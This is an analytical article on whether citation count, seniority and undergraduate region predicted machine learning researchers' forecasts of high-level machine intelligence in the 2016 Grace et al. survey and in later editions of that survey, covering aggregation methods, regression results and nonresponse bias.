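# Citation count, seniority and region as predictors of AI timelines in the 2016 Grace et al. expert survey

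## The 2016 survey and how forecasts and traits were measured

AI timelines are forecasts of when artificial intelligence will reach some level of ability, usually one near or beyond that of humans. In 2016 a team led by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, surveyed 352 machine learning researchers, mainly about when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports their forecasts and whether facts about the respondents predicted them. Neither a respondent's citation count nor the number of years since they had started a PhD made a detectable difference, but the region where they had studied as an undergraduate did. As a group, respondents who had studied in Asia gave machines a 50% chance of reaching this level within 30 years, compared with 74 years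 for those who had studied in North America.

### Who answered

The team invited all 1,634 authors who published at the 2015 NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML conferences, two of the main venues for peer-reviewed machine learning research. Of these, 21% replied between 3 May and 28 June 2016. The invitation offered payment and did not mention the survey's topic, to avoid attracting mainly people with strong views on it.

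The survey software gave each of the 352 respondents a random subset of the questions to keep the survey to about 12 minutes. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a paper on a later edition, reports that 259 people answered the central question in 2016 and another 97 answered a variant about occupations. Both figures are counts of raw replies, before unusable answers were removed. The trait analysis therefore includes at most about 259 people.

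Grace and colleagues compared respondents with a random sample of 399 authors who had not replied. The two groups hardly differed in region of undergraduate study, but respondents had spent less time in the field (8.6 years on average, against 11.1) and had fewer citations (about 2,740 on average, against 4,528). Because a few famous researchers pull the citation averages up, the log-scale averages, which correspond to roughly 365 and 600 citations, are more informative. Grace and colleagues call the differences in experience and citations small, which seems to understate the citation gap, and neither is likely to be due to chance (p-values of about 0.001 and below). These differences would bias the group forecast only if junior or less-cited researchers had different timelines from the rest.

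### What the questions asked

The main question was about "high-level machine intelligence", or HLMI, which exists once "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* has the exact wording. Respondents were told to ignore any aspect of a task where being human is an advantage in itself, such as being acceptable as a jury member. They were also told to consider whether machines could do the work, regardless of whether anyone adopted them, and to assume that science would continue without major negative disruption.

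The 2016 survey asked about machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. An earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom had asked about a machine able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The 2016 definition is stricter, so it should lead to later forecasts, other things being equal.

The smaller group of respondents forecast "full automation of labor", the point at which people could build machines to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Before making this forecast, they gave dates for four jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. Full automation sounds nearly identical to HLMI, and AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) points out that HLMI should logically come no sooner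 than full automation, since occupations are presumably a subset of tasks. Yet the group forecasts were 45 years for HLMI and 122 years for full automation, and nobody has established why. One group's answer to the HLMI question therefore should not be compared with another group's answer to the occupations question.

Each question also came in two framings, with about half of the respondents receiving each:

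- In the fixed-probabilities framing, people read three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and wrote down in how many years HLMI would reach each one.
- In the fixed-years framing, people read three horizons (10, 20 and 40 years) and wrote down how likely HLMI was by each one.

The 40 was a slip. The occupations questions used 10, 20 and 50 years, and the HLMI question should have matched them; later editions kept the error so that results would stay comparable. (The supplement to the 2017 paper gives the horizons as 10, 25 and 50 years, which does not agree with the questionnaire.)

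The two framings produced different forecasts, even though both elicit points on the same curve. In the raw medians that AI Impacts published, people in the fixed-probabilities half put a 50% chance of HLMI 40 years away, while people in the fixed-years half gave a 30% chance of HLMI within 40 years. No one knows which framing produces better forecasts, so Grace and colleagues averaged over the two.

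### From three answers to one date

Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The team combined these in four steps into one date for the whole group, called the aggregate forecast.

1. Take one respondent's three points.
2. Fit a smooth curve to them. The team used the cumulative gamma distribution, a family of curves that start at 0% today and climb towards 100%. Two numbers fix each curve: a shape $k$, which governs how abruptly it rises, and a scale $θ$, which stretches it along the time axis. The fit picks the $k$ and $θ$ that make the squared gaps between curve and answers as small as possible.
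3. Average the curves of all respondents, year by year. If $F_i(t)$ is person $i$'s probability of HLMI within $t$ years, the group's probability is $F(t) = (F_1(t) + F_2(t) + … + F_n(t))/n$.
4. Read off the year in which the averaged curve reaches 50%.

The averaging runs over probabilities and not over dates, which is easy to miss and has odd consequences. Take two invented respondents. Ana gives HLMI a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 10 and 90% within 18. Ben gives the same three probabilities at 48, 100 and 182 years. Gamma curves with shape 4 pass almost exactly through both sets of answers, and produce these values:

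| Years from now | Ana | Ben | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 0% | 25% |
| 20 | 93% | 1% | 47% |
| 26 | 99% | 2% | 50% |
| 50 | 100% | 11% | 56% |
| 100 | 100% | 50% | 75% |

The mean of Ana's and Ben's 50% years is 55, but the aggregate forecast is 26 years. Ana thinks HLMI will almost certainly have arrived by then, while Ben thinks it almost certainly won't have.

The table also shows that the averaged curve rises only nine percentage points between year 20 and year 50, so a small change in probability there shifts its 50% year a long way. If Ana kept her 50% year at 10 but became less sure of it, with her 10% point moving to about 1.5 years and her 90% point to 33, the aggregate forecast would go from 26 years to 40, even though neither person's 50% year had changed. Adding a third respondent to the original pair would lower the aggregate forecast to 14 years if that person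 agreed with Ana, or raise it to 69 if they agreed with Ben.

With hundreds of respondents, no single person can move the average that much, but the curve is still flat. The actual HLMI curve in 2016 reached 10% at 9 years and 50% at 45, so one percentage point corresponded to nearly a year on average over that range. The curve for full automation reached 10% at 20 years and 50% at 122, so one point corresponded to about two and a half years. Two groups can therefore differ by many years even when the difference in their probabilities is more modest. To show the uncertainty, the team resampled the respondents 10,000 times and drew a 95% band around the averaged curve.

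Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, also fitted a gamma curve to each person's answers, but then drew a single group curve from the median shape and median scale across people. They chose this method partly because outliers affect it less. For the 2016 answers, it gives a 50% year of 2058, close to the 2061 from averaging the curves, but the group curve is steeper. As Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, neither method can represent someone who thinks HLMI may never happen, because a gamma curve always approaches 100%.

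### How the team recorded traits

Data on respondents' backgrounds came from public sources such as academic websites, LinkedIn and Google Scholar, which also made it possible to describe people who did not reply. Citation counts and seniority are as of February 2017, about eight months after the survey closed. Seniority means years since starting a PhD, so it measures time in research and only loosely reflects age or rank.

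For region, the team used the location of each person's undergraduate institution. The shares among respondents were:

| Undergraduate region | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Asia | 30.5% |
| Europe | 27.1% |
| North America | 25.4% |
| Middle East | 7.1% |
| Other | 1.5% |
| Not found | 8.4% |

These percentages are based on 406 respondents, 54 more than the 352 in the rest of the paper, and the paper does not explain the difference. If the same shares held among the 259 people who answered the HLMI question, the regional forecasts came from about 79 people who had studied in Asia and about 66 who had studied in North America, with each group split between the two framings.

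Undergraduate region is an imperfect proxy for country of origin. "Asian respondents" here are people who took a first degree in Asia, many of whom were studying or working elsewhere by 2016. Someone who grew up in China and went to college in the United States counts as North American. Zhang and colleagues, who used the same proxy, cite an estimate that it misclassifies up to 20% of people. If these errors are unrelated to people's forecasts, they would tend to make differences between regions of origin look smaller than they are.

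Grace and colleagues drew separate aggregate curves for respondents grouped by region, by country, and by quartile of citations and seniority. They also ran a regression on all the traits together, using the 50% year from each person's fitted curve. The group dates of 30 and 74 years come from the aggregate curves, so the effect shown in the Ana and Ben example applies to them. The regression is a useful second check because it doesn't use group curves.

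### The surveys that repeated the test

Three later surveys asked similar populations for similar forecasts and again compared the answers with respondents' backgrounds.

| Survey | Venues | Contacted | Replies | HLMI forecasts | HLMI definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | NIPS, ICML | 1,634 | 352 (21%) | 259, before cleaning | Every task |
| 2019 | NeurIPS, ICML | 2,652 | 524 (20%) | 289 | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks |
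| 2022 | NeurIPS, ICML | about 4,271 | 738 (17%) | 461 | As in 2016 |
| 2023 | Six venues | 18,459 | 2,778 (15%) | 1,714 | As in 2016 |

Unlike the other surveys, the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues asked its main sample to forecast "human-level" machine intelligence, defined as machines that can collectively do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them in 2019. This definition doesn't require machines to do every task or to be cheaper than human workers. The fixed-years framing used horizons of 10, 20 and 50 years, without the 2016 error. The survey also changed its measure of career length to years since the undergraduate degree. Most of the answers arrived in September and October 2019, but a technical error had left questions out of some questionnaires, so the team collected corrected versions in March 2020. In addition to the main sample,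 49 people from the 2016 survey answered the original HLMI question again, which allows a direct comparison of their forecasts three years apart.

The 2022 survey returned to the 2016 wording. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), it ran from 12 June to 3 August and sampled a random half of the researchers who had published at the 2021 NeurIPS and ICML conferences; the other half were assigned to a separate survey. AI Impacts combined the answers as in 2016, by fitting a gamma curve to each person's answers and mixing the curves with equal weight. Much of the 2019 data is not directly comparable with either survey because its questions were altered, according to the same page.

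In October 2023 the team kept the HLMI definition but also invited authors from ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, and offered $50 for a completed survey. This produced more than six times as many HLMI forecasts as in 2016, which makes it easier to compare subgroups. Where Grace and colleagues checked, the NeurIPS and ICML authors in the 2023 sample answered much like everyone else, which suggests that wider recruitment did little to change the mix of opinion. AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ* on the surveys' methods reports that people who had studied in Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the invited population overall. They also expected HLMI earlier, so a fully representative sample would probably have produced a somewhat earlier group forecast.

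AI Impacts ran the survey for a fourth time in 2024 and released the results in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

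## Why citation count and seniority did not predict forecasts

Grace and colleagues used a regression to test whether highly cited or long-serving researchers gave different forecasts from other researchers. A regression estimates how much each trait shifts a forecast while holding the other traits fixed. It detected no effect of citation count or seniority, but the sample was so small that it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

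### How the regression worked

The quantity to explain was $M_i$, the number of years until respondent $i$'s own fitted curve reached 50%. In symbols, the model was:

$\log M_i = b_0 + b_1 C_i + b_2 S_i + b_3 W_i + b_4 P_i + r_i + e_i$

Here $C_i$ is the log of the person's citation count and $S_i$ is their seniority. $W_i$ is 1 for women, $P_i$ is 1 for people who saw the fixed-probabilities framing, and $r_i$ is an adjustment for undergraduate region. The error term $e_i$ is what the other terms leave unexplained.

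The team took the log of the years because a few people gave very large answers. When Zhang and colleagues reanalyzed the 2016 answers of 27 people who had seen the fixed-probabilities framing, the median for a 50% chance of HLMI was 47 years and the mean was 453. On a log scale, the distance from 20 years to 40 is the same as from 200 to 400. Each coefficient $b$ then corresponds to multiplying the number of years by $e^b$. The team logged citation counts too, because they are just as skewed.

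Citations and years come in different units, so the team also standardized the inputs. Based on the standard errors, one unit appears to be one standard deviation. The paper's other statistics imply that one standard deviation is roughly a sevenfold difference in citations, or about eight years of seniority.

The model includes framing because framing affects the answers and would otherwise add noise. The software assigned it at random, so it should not be correlated with respondents' traits.

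Ordinary regression squares each error, so one extreme answer can pull the whole fit towards it. The team instead used `rlm`, a robust regression function in the statistics language R, which by default squares small errors but counts large ones only in proportion to their size.

Over half of the people in the fixed-years framing gave HLMI less than a 50% chance within 40 years, the longest horizon in their questions. A remaining weakness in the outcome is that their 50% year is extrapolated, so it depends on the shape of the gamma curve.

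### What it found

The multipliers below come from the published coefficients, and the 95% intervals from adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors before converting.

| Trait | Coefficient (standard error) | p-value | Multiplier (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log citations, per unit | −0.103 (0.133) | 0.45 | 0.90 (0.70 to 1.17) |
| Seniority, per unit | 0.097 (0.131) | 0.47 | 1.10 (0.85 to 1.42) |
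| Female | −0.255 (0.394) | 0.55 | 0.78 (0.36 to 1.68) |
| Fixed-probabilities framing | −0.341 (0.168) | 0.04 | 0.71 (0.51 to 0.99) |

If a researcher expects HLMI in 40 years, the best estimate for an otherwise similar colleague with seven times the citations is 36 years, though anything from 28 to 47 is compatible with the data. For a colleague with eight more years in research, the estimate is 44 years, with a range of 34 to 57. These ranges rule out either difference doubling or halving the forecast, but not changing it by a quarter.

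Large effects remain possible between researchers whose citation counts are far apart. A researcher one standard deviation above the average has roughly fifty times as many citations as one a standard deviation below it. The multiplier between them is 0.81, with an interval of 0.48 to 1.37. At the low end of that interval, the more cited researcher would expect HLMI in about half the time.

The gender row is close to uninformative because women made up about 5% of respondents, which would be around 14 of the people who answered the HLMI question.

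The framing of the question seems to matter more than the respondent's citation count or seniority. People given fixed probabilities made forecasts about 29% shorter than people given fixed years. Zhang and colleagues found the same effect in 2019, with a log coefficient of −0.570. They describe this as 57% shorter, but a log coefficient of that size means 43% shorter. They also warn that none of their significant results would survive a correction for the number of traits they tested. For 2023, Grace and colleagues report group forecasts of 17 and 34 years under the two framings.

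Individual forecasts also varied widely for reasons that none of these traits capture. Judging from the standard errors, a typical respondent's forecast in 2016 differed from the model's prediction by a factor of at least 3.5. With that much variation and at most 259 people, a modest effect of citations or seniority would be hard to detect.

### Two limits of the test

Researchers with longer careers have had more time to collect citations, and the model included both traits. The standard errors for citations and seniority were about 0.13, compared with about 0.08 expected for a trait unrelated to the others. A correlation of roughly 0.75 to 0.8 between citations and seniority would explain the difference.

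The citation row therefore compares people who started their PhDs at the same time but have different citation counts. The seniority row compares people who have the same citation count but started their PhDs at different times. Neither row compares an eminent professor with a new PhD student, who differ in both citations and seniority.

Comparing people who differ in both citation count and seniority means adding the two coefficients, which nearly cancel. Someone one unit higher on both traits has a multiplier of 0.99. If the traits overlap as much as the standard errors suggest, the interval is about 0.83 to 1.18, narrower than for either trait alone. The evidence against a general effect of eminence is therefore somewhat stronger than the separate coefficients suggest.

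Grace and colleagues plotted forecasts by quartile of citation count and, separately, of seniority. They cite these curves, along with the regression, as evidence that neither trait predicted forecasts, but they give no dates for the quartiles. Each set of curves sorts respondents by only one trait, so correlation between the two traits cannot hide a difference, but the curves don't adjust for region or framing. A quartile of the HLMI respondents would contain about 65 people, about as many as had studied in North America, so a gap as large as the regional one should have been visible.

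The other limit is that everyone in the sample had recently published at NIPS or ICML. Citation counts still varied greatly, but the test compares more and less prominent members of one research community. It cannot show whether publishing researchers forecast differently from engineers or from people outside the field. Most respondents also had little experience, with a median career length of six years.

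Citations also reflect expertise outside AI. The highly cited respondents included statisticians, theoretical computer scientists and neuroscientists, who may have earned many of their citations in other fields.

### Researchers who did not reply

The people who did not answer the 2016 invitation were more cited and more senior than respondents, and a larger share of them were women (10%, against 5.4% of respondents; p = 0.02).

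The average non-respondent was about a quarter of a standard deviation higher than the average respondent on log citations and a third of a standard deviation higher on seniority. Based on the regression's best estimates, these differences would change the average non-respondent's forecast by less than 1%. At the extreme ends of the intervals, either trait alone would change it by around a tenth, or four to five years on a 45-year forecast.

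That is reassuring about citations and seniority, but the regression includes only people who replied. If senior sceptics tend to ignore survey invitations while junior sceptics answer them, senior and junior respondents could give similar forecasts even though senior and junior researchers in general disagree. This is less likely because the invitation did not name the topic. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out bias from characteristics they did not measure.

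Later surveys also had trouble reaching prominent researchers. In 2019, the average log citation count was 6.26 (about 520 citations) among respondents and 6.75 (about 850) among non-respondents. PhD students made up 33% of respondents and 20% of non-respondents. In 2023, people with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as invitees overall, and people working in industry were 61% as likely.

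### Later tests of citations and career length

Zhang and colleagues ran three regressions on the 289 forecasts from 2019. One included career length, one included citations, and one included both, which addresses the overlap between the two traits. The table gives their results as multipliers, apparently in standardized units again.

| Survey and model | Log citations | Career length |
|---|---|---|
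| 2016, both traits together | 0.90 (0.70 to 1.17) | 1.10 (0.85 to 1.42) |
| 2019, each trait without the other | 1.05 (0.85 to 1.29) | 0.91 (0.79 to 1.06) |
| 2019, both traits together | 1.09 (0.87 to 1.36) | 0.93 (0.79 to 1.11) |

The coefficients for the middle row are 0.046 for log citations (standard error 0.106) and −0.089 for years since the undergraduate degree (standard error 0.077), and separating the traits made little difference.

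More citations went with slightly earlier forecasts in 2016 and slightly later ones in 2019, while longer careers went with slightly later forecasts in 2016 and slightly earlier ones in 2019. Chance would tend to produce such reversals if the true effects were close to zero. Averaging the two surveys' estimates from models that include both traits, weighted by precision, gives multipliers of 1.01 for citations (0.85 to 1.19) and 0.98 for career length (0.85 to 1.13). This is only a rough check because the two surveys used different definitions of machine intelligence and career length.

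In 2023, Grace and colleagues again found no significant effect of citation count or time in the field. They report no coefficients, so it is hard to know how large an effect they could have missed. The survey collected 1,714 HLMI forecasts, but its check for participation bias used public data on a random sample of 369 respondents. If the citation test used only that sample, it probably included about 230 forecasts and would be no more sensitive than the 2016 test.

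### The most-cited researchers in an earlier survey

A different approach is to select the most prominent people in advance. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) sent a questionnaire to four groups in 2012 and 2013. One group, TOP100, was the 100 most-cited living AI authors according to Microsoft Academic Search. The others were participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI (PT-AI), participants in two conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), and members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence (EETN), which admits only published researchers.

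| Group | Replies | Median year for 10% | Median year for 50% | Median year for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOP100 | 29 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| EETN | 26 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| PT-AI | 43 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| AGI | 72 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| All | 170 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The most-cited authors gave a 50% date ten years later than the full sample, but this is weak evidence that eminent researchers are more cautious, because 72 of the 170 replies came from the AGI group, whose members were committed to pursuing general AI and gave the earliest 50% date. The Greek association is a better comparison because it also consisted of published AI researchers. Its 50% date was the same as that of the most-cited authors, and its 90% date was 23 years later. Each of these two groups had fewer than 30 people, so neither result is strong evidence.

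Müller and Bostrom describe the most-cited group as senior, older than the average academic and heavily American. Even if its forecasts had clearly differed, age or country could have been the cause. The 2016 regression at least tried to separate these factors from citations.

They also tried to find out what non-respondents thought. One keynote speaker at the philosophy conference, the AI critic Hubert Dreyfus, had told them "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire". They pressed 17 of the most-cited authors who had not replied, and two sent answers. Both expected human-level machines earlier than their group's median. Two answers are too few to show whether eminent non-respondents have later timelines, but these two don't support that worry.

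*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) repeatedly surveys top-cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy experts. It can compare these groups, but it is less suited to comparing highly cited researchers with less cited ones because it recruits people for their prominence.

Even a clear difference in forecasts would not show who was right. Experts have no track record of predicting artificial general intelligence, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out, so there is little basis for giving extra weight to the forecasts of highly cited researchers.

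## The gap between Asian and North American respondents

As a group, Asian respondents forecast a 50% chance of HLMI within 30 years (by 2046), and North American respondents within 74 years (by 2090). Grace and colleagues found a slightly wider gap between China (28 years) and the United States (76 years), the two countries with the most respondents. Many of the same people appear in both comparisons, so the country figures are not independent evidence.

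The 44-year gap between Asian and North American respondents is large compared with differences between fields. In 2017 the computer scientist Toby Walsh put an almost identical question to AI and robotics experts. The median date for a 50% chance was 2061 among his AI experts and 2065 among his roboticists. Grace and colleagues compared these with 2057 for their own machine learning researchers, so the medians for the three professional groups fell within 8 years of each other.

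### The gap in individual forecasts

The 30-year and 74-year figures come from averaged curves and can be checked against the regression on individual forecasts. The regression uses Asia as the baseline, so each multiplier below compares a region's forecasts with those of otherwise similar people who had studied in Asia.

| Undergraduate region | Coefficient (standard error) | p-value | Multiplier (95% interval) |
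|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 1.050 (0.208) | below 0.00001 | 2.9 (1.9 to 4.3) |
| Europe | 0.518 (0.215) | 0.016 | 1.7 (1.1 to 2.6) |
| Middle East | −0.228 (0.371) | 0.54 | 0.8 (0.4 to 1.6) |
| Other | −0.267 (0.583) | 0.63 | 0.8 (0.2 to 2.4) |

Even at the low end of the interval, North American forecasts were nearly twice as long as Asian ones. The regression estimated eight coefficients besides the intercept, so one or two could look significant by chance. The North American result remains significant after a strict correction for this, but the European result does not.

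European respondents' timelines were 1.7 times as long as Asian respondents', and North American timelines were about 1.7 times as long as European ones. The gap therefore reflects late North American forecasts as much as early Asian ones. People who had studied in the Middle East gave forecasts similar to the Asian group's, but there were probably fewer than 20 of them.

For a man with average citations and seniority who had studied in Asia and saw the fixed-years framing, the predicted log forecast is the model's intercept, 3.650, and $e^{3.650}$ is about 38 years. For a similar man who had studied in North America, it is 3.650 + 1.050 = 4.700, or about 110 years. The fixed-probabilities framing lowers either log forecast by 0.341.

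| Framing | Asia | Europe | North America |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed years | 38 years | 65 years | 110 years |
| Fixed probabilities | 27 years | 46 years | 78 years |

Halfway between the two framings, again on a log scale, the predictions are 32 years for Asia and 93 for North America. The Asian figure is close to the group forecast of 30 years, but the North American figure is well above the group forecast of 74. Extrapolation may be part of the reason. If someone gives HLMI a 10% chance within 40 years, their fitted 50% year is far beyond the horizons in the question, and the regression uses that distant date. In the averaged curve, the same person adds little probability by year 74, and it hardly matters whether their 50% date is 150 or 500 years away.

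The ratio between the regions is 2.5 in the group curves and 2.9 in the regression, so the gap does not depend on how the team combined the answers.

Still, the two groups overlapped a great deal because individual forecasts varied widely. If log forecasts roughly follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen North American respondent would have given a later date than a randomly chosen Asian respondent only about 70% of the time. Where respondents studied is therefore a fair predictor of a group's average forecast but a much weaker predictor of one person's.

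### Forecasts for particular jobs

The smaller set of respondents who forecast when occupations would be automated showed a gap in the same direction. The table gives the group forecasts in years from 2016.

| Occupation | Europe | North America | Asia | North America minus Asia | North America ÷ Asia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 13.2 | 10.6 | 10.2 | 0.4 | 1.04 |
| Surgeon | 46.4 | 41.0 | 31.4 | 9.6 | 1.3 |
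| Retail salesperson | 18.8 | 20.2 | 10.0 | 10.2 | 2.0 |
| AI researcher | 80.0 | 123.6 | 109.0 | 14.6 | 1.1 |
| Full automation of labor | 130.8 | 168.6 | 104.2 | 64.4 | 1.6 |

The gap in years is larger for forecasts further into the future, but the proportional gap follows a different order. It is largest for retail sales, where North American respondents expected automation to take twice as long as Asian respondents did. For AI researchers, the gap of 14.6 years is a difference of only 13%. The two groups gave nearly the same estimate for truck drivers.

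The order of the three regions also changes from job to job. Europeans gave the latest dates for truck drivers and surgeons but by far the earliest for AI researchers, 29 years earlier than the Asian group's. If some regions tended to expect everything sooner, the order would be more consistent, although noise could also explain the changes.

These results are probably very noisy. If the regional shares were the same among the 97 people who answered these questions, about 30 had studied in Asia and 25 in North America. With groups that small, and forecasts as scattered as those for HLMI, chance could easily produce a ratio between 0.5 and 2. Grace and colleagues report a significance test of region only for HLMI. The five rows also come from the same people, so their agreement in direction is weaker evidence than five separate results would be. They still provide some support for the HLMI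 finding, because the survey software randomly assigned these respondents to the occupations questions instead of the HLMI question.

The table also makes the Asian forecast of 30 years look less firm. Asian respondents asked about occupations expected full automation in 104 years, 3.5 times the Asian forecast for HLMI. For North Americans, the ratio was 2.3. Asking about occupations instead of tasks moved the Asian forecast by more than the difference between Asia and North America on HLMI, and it shrank the ratio of the North American forecast to the Asian one from 2.5 to 1.6.

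### Whether the gap recurred

Zhang and colleagues found a smaller gap in the same direction in 2019. In their model containing only demographic traits, with North America as the baseline, the coefficient for Asia was −0.472 (standard error 0.229), which means Asian forecasts were about 38% shorter. For a man with an average career length, the model implies a forecast of roughly 42 years if he had studied in Asia and 67 if he had studied in North America.

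Zhang and colleagues describe the Asian forecasts as "49% shorter". They appear to have read the coefficient from their full model, −0.495, directly as a percentage, as they did with the framing effect. Converted correctly, the coefficient means the forecasts were 39% shorter.

Zhang and colleagues write that question framing was the only significant predictor in the full model, but their table also marks the Asia coefficient as significant at the 5% level. The table seems to be right, since the coefficient is 2.15 times its standard error. They warn that no result survives a correction for multiple comparisons. This applies to the Asia coefficient too, but the warning matters most for traits nobody had reason to single out in advance. The 2016 survey had already suggested a regional difference in the same direction, so this result is more convincing than its p-value alone suggests.

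The 2019 estimate of the gap is about half the 2016 one on a log scale. The two differ by 1.8 standard errors, which chance could explain, and the surveys also defined machine intelligence differently. A striking result from a small first sample also tends to overstate the true effect. The precision-weighted average of the two surveys has North American forecasts 2.2 times as long as Asian ones (1.6 to 3.0), which is probably a better guide than the 2016 figure alone.

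In the October 2025 journal version of their paper on the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues state that in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, respondents who had studied in Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those who had studied in North America. They don't give the size of the 2022 gap, and AI Impacts' page on the 2022 survey has no regional breakdown.

In 2023, according to Grace and colleagues, Asian respondents expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else combined. This gap can't be compared directly with the 44-year gap in 2016, which was between Asia and North America, where respondents expected HLMI latest. The 2023 comparison group also included Europeans, whose 2016 forecasts were much closer to the Asian ones. The overall forecast also fell from 45 years away to 24, so the same proportional gap would cover fewer years.

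The gap can be expressed roughly as a ratio. When two groups are averaged into one curve, the combined curve must reach 50% between the dates at which the two separate curves do. If the 11-year gap is the difference between the two groups' 50% dates, the combined date of 24 years means that the Asian date is between 13 and 24 years away and everyone else's is between 24 and 35. Other respondents' forecasts would then be 1.5 to 1.8 times as long as the Asian ones. For the earlier surveys, weighting the regional coefficients by the number of respondents from each region gives a similar comparison.

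| Survey | North America ÷ Asia (95% interval) | Everyone else ÷ Asia |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2.9 (1.9 to 4.3) | about 1.9 |
| 2019, full model | 1.6 (1.0 to 2.6) | about 1.5 |
| 2022 | significant, no size published | not published |
| 2023 | significant, no size published | 1.5 to 1.8 |

Measured this way, the gap changed much less than the figures of 44 and 11 years suggest. The 2023 result is the best supported of the four because it draws on 1,609 forecasts from people whose undergraduate region was known, including 624 from Asia and 414 from North America.

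A more recent interview study, *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), covers the related question of whether AI systems that do AI research would set off a runaway acceleration in progress. Participants familiar with Chinese research communities described widespread scepticism there, and one professor from China reported that "even in China, people don't think it's possible". Several European participants described similar doubts in Germany and the United Kingdom. This does not contradict the surveys, since a researcher can expect HLMI fairly soon and still doubt that progress would then accelerate in this way. The interviews concern opinion inside China, whereas many of the survey's Asian respondents had left Asia. The study describes its international comparisons as speculative.

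### How the mix of respondents affects headline dates

Because the gap is so large, a survey's headline date depends partly on where its respondents studied. Based on the 2016 coefficients, replacing North Americans with Asians in 10% of the sample would shorten the average forecast by about 10%, or four to five years for a 45-year forecast.

The regional mix of respondents can vary a lot between surveys of AI researchers. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 people for a report on the future of AI research, and the mix was 53% North America, 20% Asia and 19% Europe (AAAI 2025). If those were the regions where respondents did their undergraduate degrees, and the 2016 differences between regions applied, a sample with this mix would have given a forecast of about 56 years until high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) instead of 45, even with no change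 in any individual's opinion.

The 2019 follow-up panel is an example of such a change in mix. Zhang and colleagues wrote to all 352 respondents from 2016, and 84 replied. Of those who replied, 14% had studied in Asia and 28% in the United States, compared with 29% and 15% of those who did not reply. Among the differences in respondents' backgrounds, only the one for Asia was significant when tested alone, and no trait significantly predicted replying in a regression that included them all.

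The researchers who responded to both surveys already had later timelines in 2016. Using only 2016 answers, Zhang and colleagues put the 50% date at 2062 for the 49 people with usable forecasts in both years, compared with 2058 for the full 2016 sample. The 2016 coefficients predict a difference of about five years from the change in regional mix. This is close to the four years observed, but with only 49 people the match could be due to chance.

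By 2019 the panel's date had moved from 2062 to 2076, though the change was not statistically significant. The newly contacted researchers gave 2060. The panel's regional mix may account for a few of the 16 years between the two groups' 2019 dates, and the panel's stricter definition of machine intelligence may account for some of the rest. The regional mix cannot explain the change in the panel's own date, because the same people gave both sets of answers.

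The main surveys, by contrast, had similar regional mixes. The shares below leave out people whose region was unknown.

| Undergraduate region | 2016 | 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 33% | 39% | 39% |
| Europe | 30% | 29% | 31% |
| North America | 28% | 27% | 26% |
| Elsewhere | 9% | 5% | 4% |

Asia's share of respondents grew, mainly displacing the Middle East and other smaller regions, whose respondents had also given early forecasts in 2016. Applying the 2016 coefficients to the 2023 regional mix barely changes the average forecast. People from Asia were less likely to respond in 2023, but correcting for this would make the headline date only about a year earlier.

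The regional gap matters for interpreting the best-known result of these surveys. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites the 2023 survey's date of 2047 and describes it as a 13-year shift from the 2022 survey's 2060, but warns that selection effects may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about the field. The regional mix in 2022 is unpublished, so its effect on that shift can't be checked directly. However, a change in where respondents had studied explains almost none of the longer-term shift in the headline date, from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey.

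## Possible explanations of the regional gap

Grace and colleagues do not explain why Asian respondents expected HLMI so much sooner, in either the 2017 preprint or the 2018 journal version. They only caution readers about using undergraduate region as a proxy. The explanations below are possibilities to check against the data, not claims by the survey team. Differences in employer explain little of the gap, and current location is unlikely to be the main cause. Upbringing or education fits better, but the published results are not enough to isolate the effect of either.

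### Careers, employers and research areas

The two groups might have differed in some way that affects forecasts but is unrelated to region. The 2016 regression adjusts for question framing, citations and seniority, but not for employer or research area.

Type of employer could help explain the gap if more of the Asian respondents worked in industry and industry researchers expected HLMI sooner. In 2016, 82% of respondents worked in academia and 21% in industry, so a few did both. Zhang and colleagues included workplace in their 2019 regression and found that academics gave forecasts about 19% longer, a difference that chance could explain (coefficient 0.176, standard error 0.177). If the share of academics were 30 percentage points higher among North American respondents than among Asian ones, that would lengthen the North American forecast by about 5%, or by 17% at the top of the 95% interval.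 Both figures are far too small to explain the gap.

In the 2019 study, Zhang and colleagues added workplace, citations, framing, familiarity with AI safety and several other variables to their demographic model. The estimated regional gap grew slightly, whereas it should have shrunk if those variables explained it.

Research area is harder to rule out because neither regression includes it. Differences between whole fields seem small, since Walsh's AI experts and roboticists gave median dates only four years apart. But there could be a difference within machine learning, for example between theorists and people who build vision systems. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked respondents which area of AI they had worked in longest, so they may already have the data for a better test.

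### Who chose to reply

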